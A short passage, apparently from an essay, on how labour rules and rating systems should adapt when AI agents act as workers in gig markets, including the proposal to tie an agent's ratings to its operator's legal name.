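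Rules on minimum pay and employment status matter for the people at the ends of the chain, such as Dana's freelancer and the person photographing shelves, even when software sets their tasks, deadlines and pay. The rules are irrelevant to the AI agents in between, which earn no wage.

Rating inflation may be weaker when the worker is software, because a client who gives it two stars isn't hurting a person's livelihood. Nobody seems to have tested this. Ben may still rate Chen generously if he knows that Chen's firm is small, or that Chen will rate him back. In that case, Airbnb's practice of publishing both reviews at the same time would be worth copying.

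A rider on a gig platform fears a bad rating because she could lose her income. An AI agent has no such fear, and its operator won't worry either if he can delete the agent and register a new one the same afternoon. The rating therefore has to be attached to the operator's legal name, which is hard to replace. If an operator retires an agent with a two-star rating, his next agent should start with two stars.
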